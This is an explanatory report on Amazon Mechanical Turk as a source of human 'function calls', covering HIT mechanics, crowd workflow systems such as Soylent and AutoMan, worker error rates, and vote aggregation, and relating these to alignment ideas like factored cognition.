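# Mechanical Turk workers as parts of a larger computation: how reliable they were and how far their values could be trusted

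## The platform and the idea of a person as a function call

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace where businesses and researchers paid strangers small sums to do tasks that computers did badly. It opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Those who posted and paid for tasks were called requesters, and those who did them were called workers. Each task was called a HIT, short for Human Intelligence Task. A worker might label a photograph or transcribe a recording, usually for a few cents. Requesters could post tasks by hand on a website, or they could have a computer program post a task, wait for a worker to answer it, and use the answer as though one of the program's own subroutines had returned it.

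Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, later borrowed this idea. Some proposed building very capable systems out of many short pieces of human thinking, or machine imitations of them, partly because they hoped that a system made of people would reason as people do and care about what people care about. Nobody has run such a system with human parts at anything near full scale. Mechanical Turk is the closest thing to a working supply of those parts, and 21 years of use left a lot of evidence about how the workers behaved.

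### One HIT from start to finish

Amazon's programming reference page *HIT* contains a sample task called "Location and Photograph Identification", in which the worker picks the image that best represents something. The requester's program posted a task like this by calling CreateHIT. At this level a HIT was simply "a question your application asks and a worker answers", as Amazon's *Creating HITs* puts it.

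The program sent the terms of the task along with the question. In the sample, the reward is 25 cents and up to five workers may answer, so five answers would cost $1.25 plus Amazon's fee. Each worker has 300 seconds to finish after accepting, and the task stays on offer for one day (86,400 seconds). Only workers who score above 18 on a certain qualification may take it. Amazon's *HIT attributes* warns that a very long time limit on a small reward can put workers off, so the requester had to choose these numbers with some care.

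The worker used a different website. She saw a list of the HITs she qualified for, pressed "Accept & Work", and a visible timer started. If she changed her mind, she could return the task, and according to Amazon's *FAQs* this would not affect her rating. If the timer ran out before she submitted an answer, the site offered the task to somebody else. Once she submitted an answer, the site offered her another task of the same kind.

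The program collected the answers with a second call, ListAssignmentsForHIT, which it could make at any time. If three of the five workers had finished, it got three answers. Each answer was a string of text inside a record. Amazon's *Retrieving results* illustrates the format with a two-question form that asks which country the worker lives in and what the weather is like there. The returned string contains "United States" and "It's currently raining lightly". The sample record identifies the worker as AZ3456EXAMPLE and shows that 65 minutes passed between accepting the task and submitting it. Amazon cautioned requesters not to draw strong conclusions from such gaps, since the worker might have stepped away from the computer.

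The requester then approved or rejected the answer. According to Amazon's *ApproveAssignment*, approval triggered two payments, the reward to the worker and the fee to Amazon. After a rejection the worker got nothing for that answer, although the requester could still reverse the decision if the worker had submitted the answer within the previous 30 days. If the requester did neither, the system approved the answer automatically after a delay the requester had set (one day, in the photograph task). Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but Amazon was not a party to their bargain with workers and took no responsibility for settling disputes over it.

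Part of this looks like an ordinary function call, since the program sends text and gets text back without needing to know what happened in between. The rest looks more like hiring. Workers saw the price and decided whether to take the task. Five workers looking at the same photographs might return five different answers. If only two people had taken the task by the end of the day, the program had two answers, and its owner could post the task again, perhaps at a higher price.

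### From a patent to a closure notice

Lilly Irani's *From Crowd Labor to Cloud Labor*, an essay she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, traces the idea to a problem Amazon had before the marketplace existed. Its online shop was full of duplicate product pages, and its engineers judged that the artificial intelligence of the day couldn't find them. Hiring a large temporary staff would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers built a website where people could check products for duplicates from their own computers, and Amazon paid them by the product.

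Venky Harinarayan and colleagues filed a provisional patent application for the method on 19 March 2001 and a full one that October. The US patent office granted the patent in March 2007. *Hybrid machine/human computing arrangement* describes a system much like a computer whose processors are people. A program breaks a job into subtasks that "any human can trivially perform" without training, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A central server sends these to "Junta Nodes", each normally a person with a computer or a phone, and assembles a result from the replies. The server also calculates a power rating for the assembled crowd, which the inventors compared to a processor's clock speed. They also allowed for some nodes to be computers that did the subtasks without a person.

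When Mechanical Turk opened to the public in 2005, its slogan was "Artificial Artificial Intelligence" (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*, 2026). The service was named after a chess-playing automaton that the Hungarian nobleman Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, a wooden figure in a turban seated at a cabinet full of gears. It beat nearly everyone it played because a chess master was hiding inside.

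The size of Mechanical Turk's workforce depends on whether one counts registered or active workers. Reports from early 2007 put it above 100,000, spread across at least 100 countries, and by January 2011 more than 500,000 people in some 190 countries had registered. Press reports were still repeating the second figure in 2026, though The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that it came from Amazon's own documentation and was not a recent count. Registration is also a weak measure of how many people were available to work. In 2018 more than 100,000 workers were available, but only about 2,000 were working at any given moment. In 2019 between 15,000 and 30,000 people in the United States completed at least one HIT in a typical month.

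In July 2026 Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers after 30 July. On 25 August it announced that the service would close on 30 September, and it did. Under Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last answers, after which the system approved any that were left.

Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk, writing little more in its notice than "Following an assessment, we've made the decision to close." Krista Pawloski, a worker since 2008 and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put fewer resources into it and workers left for rivals such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) links the closure to AI systems taking over the simple data tasks the service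 had depended on. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker, sees Amazon as walking away from a business it had built on exploiting people in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. These accounts are compatible, but none comes from anyone who made the decision.

### People as infrastructure

When Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, announced Mechanical Turk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he told his audience that they had heard of software as a service, and that this was "human-as-a-service". The attitude behind that phrase, which this report calls the function-call view, treats a worker as a function that takes in text and returns text, with no memory or interests of its own. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that the platform's design lets its customers "think of the people as software components" and feel a sense of magic about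 how cheaply the results arrive.

Irani helped build and maintain Turkopticon, then a software tool for workers, and interviewed people who ran large operations on the platform. She observed that Amazon's engineers could now call the labour pool from their code, as they might once have called an AI program. For a big requester, this was a practical necessity as well as a way of talking, because someone who commissions 10,000 workers in a few hours cannot manage them as people. "You cannot spend time exchanging email," one such requester, Dahn Tamir, told her, because reading a message cost more than the task it was about. Software decided who got paid. The founder of one crowdsourcing firm kept workers' complaints as data on how well his algorithms were managing people, and did not try to resolve the disputes.

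Irani concludes that the system treats people as "fungible cognition". If one worker gave wrong answers, refused a low price or left, it made almost no difference to the whole, since there was always someone else to take the next task. This is partly a complaint, but Irani also thought the arrangement succeeded on its own terms, and she called the result a stable and reliable infrastructure. The function-call view was a good enough approximation for the crowd as a whole.

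The idea of a person as a function call left out most of what was going on with the individual worker. Kauffman came to the platform in 2015, after a life-changing illness forced her to work from home, and she relied on it as a full-time job. She answers the suggestion that workers simply chose low pay by saying that she "had no meaningful choice". Somebody in that position remembers yesterday's tasks, has opinions about the requester, and has a strong interest in whether the requester approves her answer, which is a separate matter from whether it is right.

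### Ought's helpful stranger

Researchers at Ought, a research organisation that worked on using machine learning to support human deliberation, adopted the most explicit version of the function-call view, knowing it was a simplification. They wanted to know whether money could buy better thinking in the way it buys more computing. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* opens with questions such as how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good. Its goal is a method whose answers keep improving as people put in more hours of work.

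The method's basic part is a person called H, who studied computer science at college and has no other special knowledge. A program sends her a piece of text through a terminal, and she has 15 minutes to type a reply. If she doesn't, the program receives the word "timeout". Either way, she then leaves and never comes back. H is therefore a function from strings to strings. It is stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next. She could not answer the investment question, but she could judge whether two sentences imply a third, or think of a way one step of a plan might go wrong.

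H depends on three stated simplifications. The first is that workers are well motivated, so there is no principal–agent problem, in which hired people have their own aims and the hirer cannot easily see how hard they are trying. The second is that each worker is available only briefly. The third is that all workers have the same background knowledge, which lets Ought talk about "H" instead of many different people.

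Let f be a procedure that takes a task x and a number n, runs any ordinary computation, consults H up to n times, and returns a solution. Ought first asked about the strongest possible property, whether there is a simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some n exists for which f(x, n) solves x at least as well as g does. It gave up on this formulation as too vague to be a technical question, mainly because it is hard to judge which of two solutions to a hard problem is better. It then asked informally whether enough short tasks, composed in the right way and mostly without context, could solve any cognitive problem to any standard. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that they could not. A yes would imply that a chain of strangers, none of whom learns anything, can achieve whatever a person achieves through years of learning.

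The question matters for AI because of a training scheme called Iterated Distillation-Amplification. It starts with a crude machine agent. H carries out a single step of work with the agent as her assistant, and engineers then train the agent to reproduce quickly what the two did together. They repeat this, each time giving H the improved agent. The scheme can work only if hard problems break down into steps small enough for H to do.

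Ought acknowledged that arranging good incentives "would of course be a big challenge" and set the matter aside. That is a fair way to isolate one question, as long as readers don't take H as a description of people one can hire. The three simplifications fit Mechanical Turk workers to different degrees. Short availability appears to fit best, since the sample HIT allows five minutes, but the same workers came back day after day and learned what requesters would accept. The site encouraged them to continue by offering each of them another task of the same kind. Workers spread over many countries never had identical background knowledge. The assumption about motivation is the least accurate, because a worker's pay depended on a requester's approval, and wages were low enough to make speed matter.

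Research that grew from these ideas often uses the terms factored cognition and HCH. Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by breaking it into small questions, each of which goes to someone who sees little or nothing of the rest. HCH, which stands for "Humans consulting HCH", is an imagined extreme of this that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed. In HCH, a person answering a question can put sub-questions to other people, each of whom can do the same, and so on without limit. William Saunders has argued that picturing these people as Mechanical Turk workers suggests the wrong reasons for thinking HCH safe.

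### Three questions about "human-like" workers

The question of whether a hired worker can be assumed to be human-like involves several smaller questions, and the evidence on them differs in kind.

One question is whether a person is answering at all. Workers on Mechanical Turk agreed to use their "human intelligence and independent judgment" and not to substitute robots or scripts. Amazon capped the number of HITs a worker could do in a day, partly to catch people who broke that promise. It also checked workers' identities for tax purposes, but this established who owned an account, not whether a person had produced the answers. Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening workers in the Participation Agreement, so requesters had to rely on the worker's promise.

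Even if a person typed the answer, that person may not have been reasoning and caring in the way people ordinarily do. The requesters Irani met spent much of their effort separating workers who judged "in good faith" from those who clicked at random for the money, and all of the random clickers could have been human. A conscientious worker might still differ from the wider public in age, country or politics. How people ordinarily think also depends on the setting. Most people think more carefully about a question when a friend asks it over dinner than when it is the eightieth of the afternoon and pays 25 cents, and the platform sold the second kind of thinking.

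Whether a system built of such people inherits their good qualities depends on the procedure that combines their work as well as on the people themselves (f and H, in Ought's terms). A sound procedure can make a group more accurate than its typical member by asking several people the same question and comparing their answers. It can also prevent the members' scruples from affecting the result. In the example in Amazon's patent, a worker decides whether two photographs show the same person. She may be careful and kind, and her answer may be correct, but she cannot tell from the task whether the requester is reuniting a family or hunting a dissident.

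## Splitting a job into small tasks and joining the answers

Most requesters brought Mechanical Turk work that was already divided into small tasks. Somebody with 1,000 photographs to label could post 1,000 HITs at once, and no worker's answer depended on another's. Editing an essay or writing an article is harder to split up, because what one person does affects what the others should do. Somebody has to decide how to divide the work, and a worker who gets only one piece may not see enough of the rest to do that piece well.

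Between 2010 and 2012, several research groups built tools for jobs of this kind. The tools differ mainly in who splits the job. The programmer does it in TurKit, Soylent and AutoMan, while workers do some or all of it in CrowdForge and Turkomatic.

### TurKit: programs that survive the wait

TurKit, a toolkit from 2010, let a programmer write a JavaScript program in which a question to a worker looked like any other function call. *TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, illustrates this with a program that helps someone visit New York. The program asks a worker what is fun to see in the city, adds the answer to a list, and shows the next worker the same question and the list. After five rounds it sorts the ideas by posting them in pairs and having workers vote on which is better. Each worker sees a question and a little text, much as Ought's H would.

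Programs like this could run for days, and a crash halfway through might lose answers that the requester had already paid for. TurKit solved this with a method called crash-and-rerun. The programmer marks every expensive step with the word "once". When the program first completes such a step, TurKit stores the result in a database and reuses it on later runs, so the requester never buys the same answer twice. The other steps are quick to repeat, so the program doesn't have to keep running while workers answer. If an answer isn't ready, the program is designed to crash, and TurKit restarts it from the top a little later.

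Suppose the New York program has collected three ideas and has just posted a HIT asking for a fourth. It finds no answer and stops. When it restarts, it reads the first three ideas from the database almost instantly, detects that it has already posted the fourth HIT, and checks whether anyone has answered it.

The method works only if the program takes the same steps in the same order every time. A sorting routine that picks items at random would post different pairs after each restart, so the programmer has to store the random choices too, which early users often didn't realise. A program that ran for long enough would also spend more time replaying its earlier steps than a worker takes to answer, but this was rarely a problem in practice. The largest of 20 TurKit experiments created 956 HITs and took 10.6 seconds to replay, whereas a 1-cent task waited about four minutes on average for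 its first answer. The 20 experiments bought 29,731 answers for $364.85, or about 1.2 cents each.

Many of these experiments used a loop of improvement and voting. One worker described a photograph, another tried to improve the description, and a few more voted on which version was better. The program passed the winning version to the next worker. In one run, the first worker wrote a single line about a "lightening strike" near a tree and a building. Workers later voted four to one against a version that had drifted into praising the photographer. The sixth version described the silhouettes of the treetops, the dark blue of the sky and the many arms of the lightning.

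In these loops, workers improved the text mostly by making it longer, and later workers tended to keep the first worker's style. Workers also used the loop to decipher a badly blurred passage. Each worker saw the previous guesses, and after 12 rounds they had all but one word right. But a bad early guess could mislead everyone who saw it.

### Soylent: shortening one paragraph

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) used TurKit to let writers select text in Microsoft Word and pay workers to shorten or proofread it. The project involved 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks, and the researchers' rule of thumb was that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

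Bernstein and colleagues describe two extreme types of worker. The Lazy Turker does as little as possible to get paid. One, asked to proofread an error-filled school essay about *Of Mice and Men*, inserted a single character and submitted it. The Eager Beaver does too much. One, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, supplied ten adjectives in a row, from "principal" to "critical", and left the sentence ungrammatical. The researchers think both types are looking for a way to signal to the requester that they have done the work. Workers also introduced new mistakes by accident, for instance by changing the essay to call the novel a movie.

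Soylent's remedy was Find-Fix-Verify, a procedure that gives each worker less freedom. To shorten a paragraph, Soylent first asks ten workers to mark the parts that could be shorter. Any stretch of text that at least two of them mark goes to the next step. One test text, a blog post about Apple's iPad, predicted that publishers "are going to have to offer something different", and the wordy phrase "are going to have to" went to the next step.

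Five workers then see the paragraph with that phrase highlighted. They can read all of it but can change only the phrase. One might suggest "must". They also vote on whether the phrase could be cut. Finally, five new workers see the suggestions in random order, and each picks out at least one that has bad spelling, grammar or style and at least one that changes the meaning. A majority vote removes the bad ones. Soylent bars anyone who wrote a suggestion from this vote. The writer then sets the paragraph's length with a slider, and the software finds the combination of surviving edits that fits.

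Finding and fixing are separate tasks because a lazy worker who could do both would choose the easiest problem and ignore the rest. The split also limits the damage an eager worker can do, since nobody can edit text outside the highlighted phrase.

On five test texts, the shortest versions were 78% to 90% of the original length. Each paragraph cost $1.41 on average. The median working time was just under two minutes, but workers took another 18.5 minutes to find and accept the tasks. The blog post's three paragraphs required 158 workers and cost $4.57.

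The final vote accounted for about a quarter of the cost but reduced the share of ungrammatical edits only from 29% to 20%. Of 126 suggested edits, 37 were ungrammatical. Voters rejected 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical edits, some of which may have changed the meaning. That left 92 edits, 18 of them ungrammatical.

Soylent did better at proofreading, where voters only had to choose the best correction. Workers' suggestions were worse than in shortening, with 28 out of 62 ungrammatical. Even so, of the 49 errors in the texts, Soylent flagged 33 and fixed 29, while Word's grammar checker found only 15. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The proofreading result supports this more strongly than the shortening result does. Proofreading needed only one good suggestion that voters could recognise, but shortening needed a correct verdict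 on every suggestion, because the slider might use any of them.

### CrowdForge and Turkomatic: letting workers make the split

Soylent's programmers knew in advance that a paragraph contains phrases and that some can be shortened, but they couldn't have listed an article's sections before knowing its subject. CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, had a worker list the sections. It borrowed its structure from MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. A "partition" task divides the job, "map" tasks do the parts, and "reduce" tasks combine the results.

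The researchers split the writing of an article about New York City into small tasks. One worker wrote an outline, with headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several other workers each sent in one fact and the address of a web page that supported it. Another worker then turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph, and the software put the paragraphs one after another. Collecting facts was a separate task because the researchers thought workers wouldn't research and write a whole paragraph for the money.

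The five articles produced this way took 36 HITs and cost $3.26 each on average. For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. The group articles averaged 658 words and the individual ones 393. New workers rated each article on a five-point scale for its facts, language, structure and appeal. The group articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality.

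This was a small test. The difference between the groups just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the raters were ordinary workers who might have been impressed by length. Still, 36 strangers who never spoke to each other did at least as well as one person doing the whole task, for about the same money. The difference was larger for a chart comparing family cars. A group of workers completed it in 54 HITs for $3.70, but no single worker would produce a similar chart, even for more than that.

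The process was most vulnerable at the outline, because a single worker wrote it and every later step depended on it. One of the five articles had a bad outline, which affected the rest of the work. The researchers later had workers merge three outlines into one, on a different subject. Judges preferred the merged outline to an original one 61% of the time, and merging eliminated the worst outlines. This makes a bad split less likely, but someone still had to decide beforehand that the job was to write an article, that an article needs an outline and that workers should collect facts before writing paragraphs.

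Turkomatic left those decisions to workers as well. *AutoMan* (Barowy, Curtsinger and colleagues, 2012) describes it as a system that crowdsources even the "programming" of the task. The requester supplies the job in plain language. A worker who finds it too big splits it, and other workers can split the pieces again until each is small enough to do. Of all these systems, Turkomatic is the closest to what Ought had in mind, because its procedure needs no knowledge of the particular job.

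Turkomatic worked only in part. Its developers found that results improved substantially when the requester watched the plan develop and corrected the splits and answers. The requester knows what the job is for, whereas a worker three levels down has only another worker's description of one piece. If that description is wrong, she can follow it exactly and still produce something useless. Barowy and colleagues add that Turkomatic had no automatic control over spending or quality.

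### AutoMan: setting the price and the number of repeats

Even when the split was fixed, a requester had to guess how much to pay, how long to allow and how many workers to ask. AutoMan, an extension of the programming language Scala, made these choices automatically. For example, a programmer could write a function that took the address of a photograph of a car and returned the text on its licence plate. The programmer set a budget and a confidence level for the answer, which was 95% by default.

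AutoMan first bought just enough answers that unanimous agreement would be unlikely to happen by chance. When n workers choose at random among k options, the probability that they all choose the same one is k(1/k)<sup>n</sup>. With four options, three such workers agree one time in 16 and four agree one time in 64, so 95% confidence requires four workers. If the workers disagreed, AutoMan calculated how many more answers it needed and bought them. For a question with millions of possible answers, such as reading a licence plate, two matching answers could be enough.

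If nobody took a task, AutoMan raised both the reward and the time limit by the same factor and posted it again. Raising the reward too quickly would have given workers a reason to wait. Barowy and colleagues show that workers can't expect to gain by waiting as long as the factor is no more than 1/p, where p is the probability that a task is still available in the next round. If half the tasks are gone by then, AutoMan can safely double the reward, since a worker who waits for twice the money has only a 50% chance of getting it.

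The licence plate program ran twice on each of 72 very difficult images. It was right 91.6% of the time, at an average cost of about 12 cents per plate, and the median answer arrived in under two minutes. Programmers could also pay for speed. When the value of the programmer's time was set at $50 instead of the minimum wage, AutoMan posted extra copies of a task at the start. A task that normally took between one and three hours then finished in 68 seconds in one run and 168 seconds in another.

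In another test, one question asked workers to count the spoiled apples in a picture. They disagreed about what counted as spoiled and split almost evenly between two answers, so AutoMan kept paying for more responses until one answer was far enough ahead. Barowy and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, and AutoMan did follow its rule, but the extra money went on settling a question that the programmer had worded badly. AutoMan's confidence level is about whether workers could have agreed by chance. It rests on the assumption that they answer independently and do no worse than random guessing. If most of them misread a question in the same way, AutoMan returns their wrong answer and reports high confidence in it.

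### How much of the job a worker needs to see

The workers who rewrote phrases in Soylent could read the whole paragraph, which is more context than Ought's argument strictly allows for, but it still wasn't always enough. One technical sentence described two parts of a computer key and gave a short name for each in brackets. Two workers each shortened one half, and neither could see the other's edit. One cut the name in brackets, while the other cut the description and kept the name. Each edit was reasonable, but the halves no longer matched. Other workers cut the phrase "In this paper we argue that", presumably unaware that academic authors include it on purpose.

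Showing workers more also has drawbacks. It takes them longer to read, and they may copy one another's mistakes, as TurKit's blurred passage showed. CrowdForge's fact collectors could not see each other's facts, so they could all send in the same one. The developers considered sharing the facts but worried that workers would then follow the first few answers and stop looking for different ones.

Soylent had a feature that let users describe any editing job in their own words. In 88% of responses, workers showed that they had understood the request and made an honest attempt, but only about 71% of responses were free of errors. Requests with two requirements caused particular trouble. For example, some workers who were asked to find a picture and show that its licence allowed reuse found a picture but didn't show that it could be reused.

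Working out how to split a job can itself take a lot of work. In the most ambitious test of CrowdForge, its developers and two professional journalists tried to get workers to turn a research paper about popularity in music into a newspaper article. They first gave workers the paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for one task. After several attempts, they had workers read only the abstract and showed them how a journalist had opened a story about a different paper. The finished procedure had 31 kinds of subtask and used 262 worker judgements, at a cost of about $100.

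One of the journalists was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main point. Experts' ratings ranged from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7 for the openings, and from 1.8 to 4.4 for the passages describing the research. None of the workers mentioned an important finding of the paper, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular, though its author said many real reporters had missed it too. The $100 doesn't include the time of the researchers and journalists who worked out what to ask. The workers didn't need to understand the whole job, largely because the researchers and journalists had used their own understanding of it to write the instructions.

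### Language models in the workers' place

Programmers now use many of the same procedures with language models in place of human workers. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues rebuilt three crowd systems, including Soylent's text shortener, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their version of the shortener made 127 calls to the model on average and finished in 105 seconds. The original used between 158 and 362 workers per text and took between 44 minutes and about eight hours.

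The researchers had to change the procedure for the model. It sometimes altered quotations or proposed shortening phrases that weren't in the text, so they added ordinary code to check for both. It did better when editing, merging and deleting were separate tasks. Across the three systems, they also had to word parallel requests differently to get varied answers, whereas different people give varied answers to the same request. Because the model edited each passage separately, the results could still have abrupt transitions, as they did with human workers.

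With language models, dividing the work was also less clearly worthwhile than it had been with people. A single request to shorten the text took nine seconds, but the result averaged 126 words whatever length the writer wanted, and stating a target helped mainly when the target was short. In a separate story-writing test, Mechanical Turk workers preferred the story from the divided procedure by 112 votes to 88, but slightly more of them found the single-request story coherent. Some of the splitting was necessary only because GPT-3.5 could take in so little text at once, a limit that matters much less for current models. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) reports that when Wu and colleagues had students rebuild crowd procedures with language models, the results varied greatly with the complexity of the task.

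These patterns are still used with newer models. The agent system in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes a library of them. One gives a goal to a planner and a team of parallel workers, which resembles CrowdForge with a model writing the outline. Another uses a new worker for each round of reasoning and a new verifier to check the answer, much as Soylent brought in new people to vote.

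The purest example of a fixed split is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves. The system used a separate model call for each move and included only the information needed for that move. It sampled answers until one led by a set number of votes, and discarded badly formatted replies because these often came with bad reasoning. It completed all the moves without an error, using fairly small models.

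Each move in the puzzle is a small, self-contained task, and the position of the disks shows the next worker everything that matters about the earlier moves. Essay writing has no equivalent of such moves or positions. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given and describe finding the best way to divide a task automatically as an open question.

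## How often workers err, and how repeated answers are combined

Most requesters on Mechanical Turk guarded against mistakes by giving the same task to several workers and combining their answers, much as the Towers of Hanoi system did. How much this redundancy helps depends on how often a single worker is wrong and whether different workers are wrong about the same things.

### Workers compared with experts

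Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave workers five language tasks for which experts had already supplied answers. Ten workers answered each question, and the 21,690 answers cost $25.82 in total.

In the first task, workers read 100 news headlines, such as "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'". They rated each one from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive or negative it was overall. The researchers compared these ratings with those of six experts using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 between a single expert's ratings and those of the other experts.

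When workers' answers were averaged, it took a mean of four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but overall tone took five, joy seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers together fell slightly short of one expert.

The four-to-one figure applies only to the headlines. For the other tasks, Snow and colleagues compared the combined answers of ten workers with whatever standard they had:

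| Task | Ten workers combined | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.952 with published scores | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed with one another on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | No expert figure for the same task |
| Choose the right meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best software |

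In the last task, the workers' majority answer differed from the experts' answer in only one of 177 examples. That example began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", and the expert data wrongly listed this president as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers disagreed with that label. With it corrected, the majority answers were 100% accurate.

In all of these tasks, workers gave a number or chose from a short list. That makes them easier than the open-ended jobs in Soylent, where about 30% of results were poor. Some workers were very accurate, others were careless, and a few gave nearly random answers. Since workers could do as many tasks as they liked, a handful did much of the work, and one careless person among them could spoil a large share of the data.

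Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, measured how large that share could be. They paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and note what it needed. This task had no right answer that a requester could check, unlike the "president" task. In two days, 58 workers supplied 210 ratings of 14 articles.

Of the 210 comments, 102 (48.6%) were useless. Some workers wrote "None" or "well written", and others pasted the same suggestion under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in less than a minute, which was probably too little time to read the article. In total, 58.6% of the ratings were suspect because of a useless comment, a time under one minute, or both. Just eight workers supplied 73% of the suspect answers.

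The researchers then had workers count each article's references, images and sections and summarise it in four to six keywords before rating it. The share of useless comments fell to 2.5%, and the median time on the task rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. The correlation between the workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

Kittur and colleagues wanted to make a believable fake answer as much work as an honest one. They also thought workers would realise from the questions that somebody would check their answers. The results may also have improved because the second group of workers was larger, each worker rated fewer articles, and the researchers' refusal to pay for bad answers in the first round had put off the worst offenders. With only 14 articles, the rise in correlation could easily be chance, but the drop from 102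 useless comments to seven is too large for that. Much of a worker's apparent error rate therefore depends on the task, and no single figure describes how accurate Mechanical Turk workers are.

### Counting votes

Suppose each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake makes another's no more likely. The requester asks an odd number of workers, 2N + 1, and takes the majority answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the probability q that this answer is right:

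q = Σ<sub>i=0..N</sub> C(2N+1, i) · p<sup>2N+1−i</sup> · (1−p)<sup>i</sup>

Here i is the number of workers who are wrong, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. The sum covers every case in which the wrong answers are a minority.

If three workers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Five workers bring this to 94.2% and seven to 96.7%, so each extra pair of votes adds less than the pair before it.

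Majority voting only amplifies workers' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If workers are right exactly half the time, extra votes add nothing. If they are right 40% of the time, the majority of three votes is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more votes lowers accuracy further.

Giving every worker an equal vote can also be a mistake. If three workers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the requester would do better to ask only the best one. Sheng and colleagues worked out how far apart three workers' accuracies can be before this happens. When the middle worker is right 70% of the time, the limit is about nine percentage points on either side.

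Errors matter more in a long chain of reasoning than in labelling photographs, where a mistake spoils only one label. If a job has 20 steps that must all be right, and each depends on one worker who is right 80% of the time, the job succeeds with probability 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or 1.2%. Three votes a step raise this to 11%. Five votes make each step 94% accurate, but the job still succeeds only about 30% of the time. Getting above 90% would take 15 votes a step, or 300 answers in all.

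This calculation is harsh because it treats every mistake as fatal, when in practice a later worker may notice an earlier mistake. The result is still encouraging, because the number of answers needed grows fairly slowly as the required reliability rises. Collecting 15 times as many answers turns a job that almost always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. Christiano's "reliability amplification", a proposal for building a dependable AI system out of undependable parts, relies on the same effect.

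Voting also requires answers that can match, and two workers who each write a good paragraph will almost never write the same one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* that researchers have rarely studied how to combine answers to open tasks such as translation, because their quality is hard to control. Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify avoided the need for matching text by having new workers vote on what others had written.

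### Learning how each worker goes wrong

A requester who knew each worker's accuracy could give more weight to answers from the more accurate workers. Usually she doesn't know it, and she can't calculate it without the correct answers, which she is paying the workers to find.

Long before Mechanical Turk existed, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers, for example when several doctors take the same patient's history and their records differ. Their method became the basis of most later work on combining crowd answers.

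It describes each worker by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a worker who judges whether claims are true:

| | Worker answers "true" | Worker answers "false" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Claim is false** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This worker accepts 30% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones, so she is slightly biased towards answering "true", which a single accuracy score would not show.

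The method then alternates between guessing the answers and guessing the matrices. Suppose five workers judge whether each of many pairs of photographs shows the same person, and half of the pairs do. Four workers are right 80% of the time. The fifth, Dan, has mixed up the two buttons and is right only 10% of the time.

The method first takes the majority vote on every pair as a provisional answer. Because Dan's vote counts as much as anyone's, these provisional answers are right only 83.5% of the time. The method then fills in each worker's matrix by comparing that worker's answers with the provisional ones. The four ordinary workers each agree with the provisional answers about 81% of the time, and Dan about 26%.

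Next it goes back to each pair and works out the answer again, using the matrices. For each possible answer k, it multiplies together how common k is overall and, for every worker, how often that worker gives the response she gave when the truth is k:

P(truth is k) ∝ π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1</sub>(k, y<sub>1</sub>) × θ<sub>2</sub>(k, y<sub>2</sub>) × …

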